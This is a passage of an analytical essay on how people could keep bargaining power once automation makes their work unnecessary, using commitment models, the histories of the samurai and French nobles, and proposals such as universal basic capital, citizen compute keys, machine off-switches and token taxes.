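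Suppose the owners of an automated economy promise everyone else a total of 30 a year. The others can't hurt them by stopping work, but they can boycott, obstruct and vandalise, which would cost the owners 8 a year. Owners who care only about money will break the promise, because they save 30 and lose 8. Everyone can foresee this when the promise is made, so only 8 of the 30 is believable, because paying 8 costs the owners no more than the disruption it prevents.

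Anything that makes breaking the promise more expensive raises that figure. In the table, each row adds one safeguard to those above it.

| Safeguard | Adds to the cost of breaking the promise | Believable payment |
|---|---|---|
| People's own protests | 8 | 8 |
| A court that fines defaulters 20 a year, with half its orders carried out | 10 | 18 |
| A constitution that would cost 5 a year to get around | 5 | 23 |
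| Rival owners who stop dealing with defaulters | 7 | 30 |

The court's contribution depends entirely on the officials who carry out its orders. If the owners ran the software that collected the fines, the court's contribution would fall from 10 to zero, and the believable payment would drop to 20 even though the law hadn't changed. Conscience also matters, because an owner who would pay 22 a year to avoid being a cheat will keep the promise without any court.

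The amount people can cost the owners can also shrink over time. Suppose it is 40 this year, while some human work is still needed, and falls by 8 each year until it settles at 8. If the owners promise to pay 30 a year, they will keep the promise for two years and then pay 24, 16 and finally 8, without anyone having to announce that the social contract has ended.

Some laboratory evidence supports the theory. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports an experiment in which groups bargained under different rules. Outcomes improved when players had more ways to bind themselves, even if using them meant that someone had to give up power. But players cooperated more than the theory predicted when they could hardly bind themselves. The players were volunteers bargaining over small sums, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a ruler would behave with an economy at stake, though it does suggest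 that 8 may be too pessimistic for real people.

### Slow losses and sudden ones

If people can see their position getting worse, they have a reason to act early. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out when a declining side will fight even though both sides know exactly how strong the other is. The side growing stronger can't credibly promise to give up what it could soon win by force.

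Suppose everything that owners and workers will ever have to divide is worth 100, and a fight would destroy 20 of it and leave the rest to the winner. Workers have a 50 per cent chance of winning this year, so a fight is worth 40 to each side (half of 80). Next year the workers' chance will be only 20 per cent. Owners could then expect 64 from a fight and would never settle for less, which leaves workers at most 36. So workers fight now. A peaceful split of 45 for workers and 55 for owners would have been better for both, but workers know that owners would break that agreement next year. If the workers' chance were going to fall only to 30 per cent, owners could credibly promise them up to 44, and workers would have no reason to fight.

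With a fifth of everything at risk, the chance of winning has to drop by more than 25 percentage points before fighting is worthwhile. The drop also has to be quick. Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which the two sides bargain over things that are themselves sources of power, such as a strategic hill. They fight only if a single concession would shift the balance a long way. If each concession shifts it only slightly, the stronger side keeps asking for a little more, always little enough that giving way is no worse than resisting, and the weaker side keeps giving way.

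People could lose nearly all their bargaining power to automation without a confrontation if it happened gradually. If machines took over the ports one year, part of the police a few years later and the tax office after that, there might never be a year in which revolt was clearly the better choice. If an army replaced most of its soldiers within months, people would have a stronger reason to resist while they still could.

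In the model, each of the two sides acts as one and knows its chances. Real workers disagree with one another, and forecasts of full automation differ by decades, so many workers would miss the moment to act even if there were one. They are therefore more likely to lose quietly, and less likely to revolt at the right time, than the model suggests.

### What a vote can bind

The vote was one answer to this problem. On Acemoglu and Robinson's account of nineteenth-century reform, it replaced promises that nobody believed, because a majority that sets the taxes itself doesn't have to trust anybody. In their model, only a full transfer works. Extending the vote to some poor people while the rich kept a majority would have bound nobody. (They later had to correct the formal result about when rulers grant the vote, as *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes, though the idea of the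 vote as a binding device doesn't depend on its exact form.)

The model assumes that nobody can take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson admit in a footnote that coups happen, but argue that excluding people becomes costly once they have formed parties. Yet Black voters in the American South still lost the vote. The vote is therefore better understood as another safeguard that makes breaking a promise more expensive. If a coup would cost the owners 40 a year in the earlier example, a payment of 30 is safe. If automated police cut that cost to 15, the owners can credibly promise only 23, which is the 15 plus the 8 from protests.

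A second limit is that rich people can avoid tax. In the model, they do this by moving their assets out of the market and into untaxed, less efficient production at home. If assets that earn 100 in the market would produce 60 at home, voters can't usefully set a tax above 40 per cent. If home production reaches 95, the limit falls to 5 per cent. Nineteenth-century factory owners could produce little with a cotton mill at home, but Carvalho's self-sufficient family would be much closer to 95. Even a secure vote would then be worth little unless the state could tax the robots themselves.

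### Would owners hold one another to the deal?

Rival owners supplied the last 7 in the table, and some people expect them to be the main reason owners keep their obligations. On this view, owners respect obligations they could ignore because each fears being the next to have its property taken. If the strong may take from the weak whenever it suits them, every owner except the strongest is in danger.

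Like the rule among Vanderschraaf's farmers, this works against a single cheat but could fail if all the owners agreed to drop everyone else. Trammell and Ho warn that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could end such an arrangement. Carvalho imagines an elite club whose members trade critical resources only with each other.

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) analyses this kind of choice. In its model, any group with more than half the total strength can eliminate the others. If there are two owners, with strengths of 12 and 11, the stronger takes everything. If there is also a third, with a strength of 10, any two could rob the other, but the weaker of the two refuses, because that would leave them alone with someone stronger. All three are therefore safe. A fourth owner, with a strength of 9, removes this protection. Any three can now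 rob the other, because the three who remain would be safe from one another.

What about a thousand people with no strength at all? Robbing them leaves the balance among the three owners exactly as it was, so it puts none of the three in danger. The fear of being next protects people whose removal would upset the balance among those who remain, and powerless people don't affect it. (An unequal division of the proceeds might upset it, which gives the weaker owners a reason to insist on equal shares but no reason to refuse.)

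British landowners did something close to this between about 1750 and 1850, when the parliament they dominated passed some 4,000 acts enclosing common land. Villagers with a recognised legal right usually got a plot or some money in exchange, but many who had grazed a cow or gathered firewood only by custom got nothing. Landowners didn't become nervous about their own estates, because the acts clearly distinguished legal title from custom, and they all had legal title.

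The same model gives a more hopeful result when two owners have 12 and 11 units of power and the people together have 10, perhaps because their votes still decide who commands some of the police. Neither owner alone can defeat the other two parties combined, and the weaker owner won't join the stronger against the people for fear of being next. So even if people without work had less power than the owners, a modest amount could protect them if the powerful were divided and nobody could win without them.

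### Samurai and French nobles

Some groups have kept their privileges after others took over their function. Japan's samurai were hereditary warriors who lived on stipends, paid mostly in rice. The country was at peace for more than two hundred years after the early seventeenth century, so they did little fighting, although many worked as officials. Carvalho compares people facing AGI with the samurai after 1868, when a new government took power in the emperor's name and superb swordsmen were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles.

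The stipends fell in stages. In one group of retainers, cuts completed in January 1870 reduced the largest stipends by up to 97 per cent and left members with an average of 15 koku of rice (about 2,700 litres), according to *National Unification and Land Reform in the Modernization Process of Japan (2)*. The central government then took over stipend payments from the feudal domains. According to Samurai Archives, an online reference work, stipends were taking up as much as half of state revenue by 1873, and the government began to tax them. That December it offered samurai on small stipends a buy-out, half in cash and half in certificates, according to the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend (25Yen)*. It extended the offer to all samurai in 1874 and made it compulsory in 1876.

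*Samurai disestablished* gives the final terms. Samurai with stipends of 1,000 yen a year or more got bonds worth 5 to 7.5 years' income, paying 5 per cent interest. Those with smaller stipends got bonds worth up to 14 years' income, paying up to 7 per cent. The interest therefore replaced only 25 to 38 per cent of a large stipend but as much as 98 per cent of a small one. But the interest was a fixed sum of money, whereas a stipend passed from parent to child and came in rice or followed its price. Prices rose steeply over the next few years, and many families sold their bonds.

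Several groups of samurai revolted. According to Samurai Archives' *Meiji period*, the Satsuma Rebellion of 1877 was both the largest revolt and the decisive one. Its leader, Saigō Takamori, had helped to found the government he was fighting. A largely conscript army defeated him within eight months. The samurai revolted only after the state had a replacement for them, and by that point, in Powell's account, a declining side has already missed its chance.

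In France the nobles' privileges lasted much longer. In *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Alexis de Tocqueville described how royal officials gradually took over the local government that lords had once provided. Nobles still collected dues from peasants and were exempt from the main direct tax. Tocqueville thought peasants had put up with these burdens while lords gave them order and justice in return, but found the dues intolerable once the lords gave nothing. In August 1789, with the state bankrupt and country houses burning, the National Assembly voted to abolish the feudal system. Later historians have objected that many nobles still commanded regiments, sat as judges or invested in mines, and that they paid some taxes. Even so, the nobles kept most of their privileges for a century after losing much of what had justified them.

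Neither history suggests that the terms become fixed at a single moment. Privileges survived for generations after losing their original purpose, then disappeared within a few years when the state was short of money and somebody could enforce the change. Those who lost their privileges could still take part in politics. After 1877, many former samurai turned from rebellion to campaigning for an elected parliament, which first met in 1890.

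People without work would have some advantages over the samurai and nobles, who were small minorities living off the labour of a resentful majority. After automation the dependents would be the majority, and machines would do the work. If land and energy were plentiful, supporting the dependents would take far less than half of state revenue. But samurai had weapons and training, and nobles had estates and friends at court. People with only a vote and an allowance would have less to fight with if the state wanted to save money.

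### Bargaining before the leverage goes

Powell's reasoning suggests that people should bargain while their work still matters. But if full automation is fifty years away, workers who strike over it now lose pay for a distant benefit, and they may prompt employers to automate sooner. A deal with today's companies also doesn't bind companies founded later, so a law would have to cover them.

People can rely on a promise of future payments only as far as they can still enforce it, but something they receive now may be harder to take back. In the example where their leverage falls from 40 to 8, people could use the first four years, while most still have wages, to demand shares instead of income. They could get shares worth 40, 32, 24 and 16, or 112 in all. If shares pay 5 per cent, that is 5.6 a year permanently. Adding the 8 they can always extract makes nearly 14, which is much better than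 8 but less than half of the promised 30. This assumes that seizing the shares would hurt the owners more than stopping a payment would, as the samurai's bonds proved safer than their stipends.

People could also bargain over procedure, such as how many officials must approve an order before automated police act on it. A parliament can usually repeal what an earlier one passed, so such rules would need constitutional protection or a design that is physically hard to alter. Finnveden and colleagues' machinery could in principle enforce a promise to the public as reliably as it would enforce a dictator's orders. But if it could never be changed, it would stop the terms from eroding by fixing them in place, including any mistakes, for people who never agreed to them. One solution is to let a term change only with the consent of those it protects.

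The United States has a rule of this kind. In 1787 the small states could refuse to join the new union, and a delegate from Delaware warned that they might find a foreign ally. They won equal representation in the Senate, and under the constitution no state can lose it without its own consent. The small states gave up that leverage long ago, but the rule still holds, partly because courts and both parties treat the constitution as binding and partly because the small states' senators can vote to defend it. As a result, California, with about 39 million people, has the same two senators as Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000.

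## What could give people bargaining power other than their work?

Wyoming keeps its two Senate seats partly because its senators can vote against any attempt to take them away. People whose work was no longer necessary would also need a lasting way to make others lose something by refusing their demands. The amount they received would not reliably show whether they had that power.

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing the income from AI by how much control each would give people over the capital that produces it, such as data centres, robots and the companies that own them.

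| Proposal | Does it raise people's fallback? | Can they use it to disrupt production? | Who must enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | No | No | Donors, against each other |
| Basic income | Against employers, but not against the government | No | The government that pays it |
| Sovereign wealth fund (capital the state owns) | The same, if it pays a dividend | Only through the government | The government |
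| Universal basic capital (shares each person owns) | Yes, while the law protects it | Slightly, through shareholder votes | Courts and police |
| Capital with an off switch | Yes | Yes, if others need the machines | Partly the hardware, partly whoever inspects it |

### Payments from the government

Philanthropy adds nothing to people's bargaining power, because a donor can withdraw the gift in a dispute. A basic income of 20 a year from the state would help people hold out longer against an employer or a landlord, but not against the government, which could stop paying it.

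The forum essay *Automation and political power* suggests making such threats harder by dividing the payments among unrelated funds, or by having each country pay people everywhere. If ten funds each paid a tenth of a critic's income, an official who controlled one fund could cut off only that tenth. But if all ten funds were in the same country, a single law could stop all the payments.

A government can also let a payment shrink relative to owners' income without cutting it. Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their own income. Suppose owners earn 100 a year and pay 30 of it to everyone else. If their income grows by 10 per cent a year after inflation and the payment only keeps up with prices, the payment falls from 30 per cent of their income to less than 5 per cent within 20 years.

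A sovereign wealth fund gives the state a stronger position against companies. Trammell and Ho point out that a shareholder receives dividends wherever a company moves, while a government may be unable to tax a company that leaves. As a shareholder, the state can also vote on how the company behaves. Whether people gain any leverage from the fund depends on their control over the state. Norway's voters have kept that control, whereas a governor's veto halved the dividend that Alaska's fund pays residents. A large fund, like oil, also gives a government income that doesn't depend on taxpayers.

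### Shares that people own themselves

Under universal basic capital, each person would own shares and live partly on the dividends. The payments would grow with the companies' profits, and a government couldn't stop them just by leaving them out of next year's budget. Britain has tried something similar on a small scale. From 2005 the government gave newborns a savings account, usually with £250 in it. A later government stopped these payments, but children who already had accounts kept them.

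Shareholders can vote too, though one person among millions has almost no influence on a company. Trammell and Ho note that a public fund might give people more control than shares held individually would, if the fund used its votes aggressively.

They also ask why the state should hand out shares when it could pay cash and let people buy their own. One of their answers is that wide ownership may protect everyone, including people who own nothing, from a few very powerful owners. Because individuals would get this protection whether or not they owned shares themselves, they would buy too few and sell too many.

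Suppose 1,000 ordinary people own one share each, and every share they keep adds 0.01 to each person's income by strengthening the group's leverage. A rich buyer offers 5 more than a share's dividends are worth. Each seller gains 5 and loses only 0.01 from their own sale, so selling looks sensible. But if all 1,000 sell, each gains 5 and loses 10.

Poor people would be under the most pressure to sell their capital. In the early 1990s, Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for a little cash, and others put theirs into funds that later collapsed. Growiec and colleagues conclude that people must not be able to transfer their universal capital, or it would stop reducing inequality. Such a ban can last. In 1971 the United States gave Alaska Natives shares in new regional corporations and barred them from selling for 20 years.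 Congress later extended the ban until a corporation's shareholders vote to lift it.

A ban on selling shares doesn't protect their owners from a change in the law. Shares, like other property, have value only to the extent that courts and police will enforce the owner's rights. In 1972 Idi Amin gave most of Uganda's Asian minority 90 days to leave, and his government took their businesses. Although they had owned much of the country's trade and industry, they couldn't stop him because the soldiers obeyed him.

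A government could do the same thing more quietly. If people own 50 of a company's 100 shares, a new law could let the company issue 900 more to its managers, which would reduce the people's stake from 50 per cent to 5. It could also leave the shares alone and tax the dividends at 100 per cent.

A rule that stops poor people from selling their shares would also make those shares easier to take away. Shares that nobody may sell would have to be a separate legal class, and a government could cancel that class without touching anyone else's property. England's enclosure acts made a similar distinction between legal title and custom. If ordinary people held the same kind of shares as the rich, an attack on those shares would alarm the rich as well.

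### Copying the strike

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, warns that wealth "can prove fleeting" if a government later withholds it. It suggests giving every citizen a unique key to a portion of the country's compute. Only that citizen could activate that compute or lease it to others. The paper compares this control to workers' power to withhold their labour.

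The comparison holds only if other people's machines need that compute. Suppose all machines together produce 100 and citizens own a fifth of them, which earns them 20. If the machines' outputs add together, citizens who switch theirs off lose 20 and the other owners lose nothing. Workers in Restrepo's model have the same problem after AGI. If each unit of compute also runs a robot that somebody else owns, switching it off hurts the robot's owner too. In Nash's theory, a threat is worth half the difference between the other side's loss and the loss to the people making it.

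| What citizens can stop | Citizens lose | Other owners lose | Value of the threat to citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own fifth of the machines, which work separately | 20 | 0 | −10, so they wouldn't make it |
| Their own fifth of the compute, which also runs others' robots | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Every machine in the country | 20 | 80 | 30 |

Keys to compute would still leave people better off if bargaining failed, because people could use the compute to produce things for themselves. *The blind spot in AI distribution debates* argues for universal access to AI, compute and automated tools on the grounds that people who only receive an income lose their agency. This access would help most if people also had energy and materials.

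*Automation and political power* proposes something much closer to the last row. Every automated machine would contain a security chip and would stop unless it regularly received a cryptographic code that is extremely hard to forge. Each person's approval would count by default, but they could withdraw it at any time. A special body would send out the codes only while enough people, for example 75 per cent, still approved.

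Slightly more than a quarter of the population could then halt the economy. Withdrawing approval would also be easier than striking, because someone who did it alone would lose no pay. But a government that could see who had withdrawn approval might punish them, so the system would need something like a secret ballot.

The chips would do some of the work of courts and police, but somebody would still have to stop owners from removing the chips or secretly building machines without them, and make sure that the special body counted honestly. Rulers would most want to exempt the automated police and army. If they succeeded, they could use those machines to force people to restore their approval.

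A working switch would be dangerous in other ways. A quarter of the population could cut off food and hospital care for everyone else, and a foreign government that stole enough keys could do the same. Trammell and Ho include the kill switch mainly to show how far control over capital could go, and they warn of "immense risks" in fitting critical infrastructure with devices that can destroy it. A switch that only pauses a machine is much safer, because people can restart the machine when the dispute ends.

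Exempting essential services such as hospitals, water and food production would also make the system safer and keep most of the leverage. In a stoppage, the owners might then lose 60 instead of 80, and the citizens 5 instead of 20. The threat would be worth 27.5, down from 30.

A violent relative, a gang or an official could also force someone to hand over an individual key. Secret ballots protect voters from this pressure because nobody can check how they voted, but whoever leases a key can easily check that it works. Poor people might lease their keys for fifty years to pay a debt, which would amount to a sale. A law could limit leases to a year at a time, much as American law stops people from borrowing against future Social Security payments.

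### Taxing AI while people still have leverage

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. AI companies already charge by the token, and they would owe the government a percentage of those sales. Each country would tax the tokens that people used there, so a company couldn't avoid the tax by moving its data centres, and countries without AI companies would also get revenue.

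Cloud companies, which run the models on their computers, would check the token counts. If they couldn't verify a count, the government would charge a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the AI company's own systems. Irwin and colleagues admit that there is no reliable way yet to check the counts without this inside access. A firm could also avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers. Another obstacle for small countries is that the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax digital services.

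They want governments to pass the tax before losing all incentive to look after their citizens. But they suggest it could apply only after AI has produced very large profits, to avoid discouraging innovation. Governments could do both by passing the tax now and having it take effect once profits reach a set threshold. But by the time the tax was about to start, the AI companies would have the most money to lobby for repeal, and workers might have lost the leverage that got it passed. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* similarly says governments should demand public stakes in AI companies before those companies have captured the gains.

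A token tax also gives money to the government without giving people a way to make it share. INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration* announces a talk Irwin gave in October 2026 and presents the tax as a check on concentrated power. The tax would leave AI companies with less to spend on lobbying, but revenue from tokens, like revenue from oil, could also make a government less dependent on its people. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a government would gain a little when ordinary people had money to spend. That gain would disappear if the money came from the government. A government that paid someone 100 and taxed the 20 they spent on AI at 10 per cent would get back 2.

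Growiec and colleagues find that token taxes are the least effective of the policies they compare at reducing inequality in the long run. They expect AI software to become abundant while the chips and robots that run it stay scarce. Most income would then go to the owners of the hardware, and a tax on software would not reach it.

Another proposal would make companies buy a government permit before building robots or compute, with the proceeds going to everyone as a dividend. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario that uses such permits to limit economic growth to one doubling a year, when only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs. Permits are harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, and a government can refuse to sell more of them. But this gives the government leverage only while companies want to expand. Permits that expired every few years would preserve that leverage for longer.

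### Keeping people useful

Drago and Laine would rather delay the point when people need a source of bargaining power other than their work. They want developers to build tools that make people more productive instead of agents that replace them. Their examples include better ways for people to direct AI, models that small businesses can adapt with their local knowledge, and systems that let people control and sell their data. Unlike every proposal on Trammell and Ho's scale, this approach would need no enforcement if it worked, because employers would look after useful people for their own benefit.

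Later, each person might have an AI agent that shared their tastes and judgement and earned an income for them. The state would tax that income, so it would still have a reason to want the person to prosper.

Competition could defeat a plan that relies on people working with AI tools. Suppose a person with AI tools produces $100 of output at a cost of $60, while AI alone produces $98 at a cost of $20. The company earns $40 with the person and $78 without, even though the person adds $2 of output. Drago and Laine describe the same pressure elsewhere in their essays, where firms that keep their junior staff lose to competitors that don't. Personal agents face the same problem. A company could instead use an agent with no owner to pay, unless the personal agent's owner knew something valuable that the company couldn't learn another way.

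A law could require companies to keep people involved. Drago and Laine suggest banning AI systems from owning assets, sitting on boards or serving as senior executives. This would preserve some human control, but only for the few people in those posts. A broader law requiring human approval throughout the economy would work much like the authorisation scheme, and companies would have the same reason to move to countries without such a law.

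Drago and Laine accept that their approach would not work permanently. They hope it would give politics time to catch up and let more people acquire a share of the AI economy while their work can still earn them one. But there may be less time than they thought. In April 2025 they estimated that AI was almost seven years from completing month-long software tasks with 80 per cent reliability, assuming that the length of task it could handle doubled every seven months. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that speed, the same progress would take roughly three and a half years.

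Developers can still choose what to build, and a government could pay for research that the market neglects. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* describes a race between people building AI that empowers humans and people trying to make human labour worthless. Kulveit suspects that those who have staked their careers and fortunes on making labour worthless will try hard not to notice that they had a choice. Delaying them could be valuable even if they eventually win. In the earlier example of workers losing their leverage over several years, each extra year gave the workers another chance to bargain for shares.

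### What governments and companies had adopted by late 2026

No country had introduced a permanent universal basic income by September 2026, according to Growiec and colleagues. Alaska and Norway set up their funds with oil money long before modern AI. A 2025 US law created a very small form of universal capital by providing $1,000 in an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. An account that grew by 5 per cent a year would hold about $2,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, enough to pay about $120 a year.

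Larger plans were still proposals. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June. The bill would impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares into a sovereign wealth fund. The government could then have a very large say in how those companies behave. By contrast, the plan in Axios's *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026), from a House candidate in New York, is mainly a way to share AI companies' gains.

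OpenAI has also proposed a national fund, paid for partly by AI companies, that would give money directly to citizens (Small, 2026, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss*). Publishing the proposal did not commit OpenAI to pay into such a fund.

Taxes on AI have attracted more interest from lawmakers. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported that progressives in Washington were discussing taxes on tokens and on data centres' energy use. By September there was a bill to tax tokens. The revenue would pay for work in construction, child care and elder care if AI caused mass unemployment, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists many other options for local, state and federal governments. It marks the levels of government where policymakers have proposed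 or enacted each kind of tax, but it doesn't separate proposals from enacted taxes, so it can't be used to count the taxes in force.

No government or company appears to have given the public a right to switch off machines or withhold approval for production. But AI companies can already cut off any customer who uses a model on their servers.
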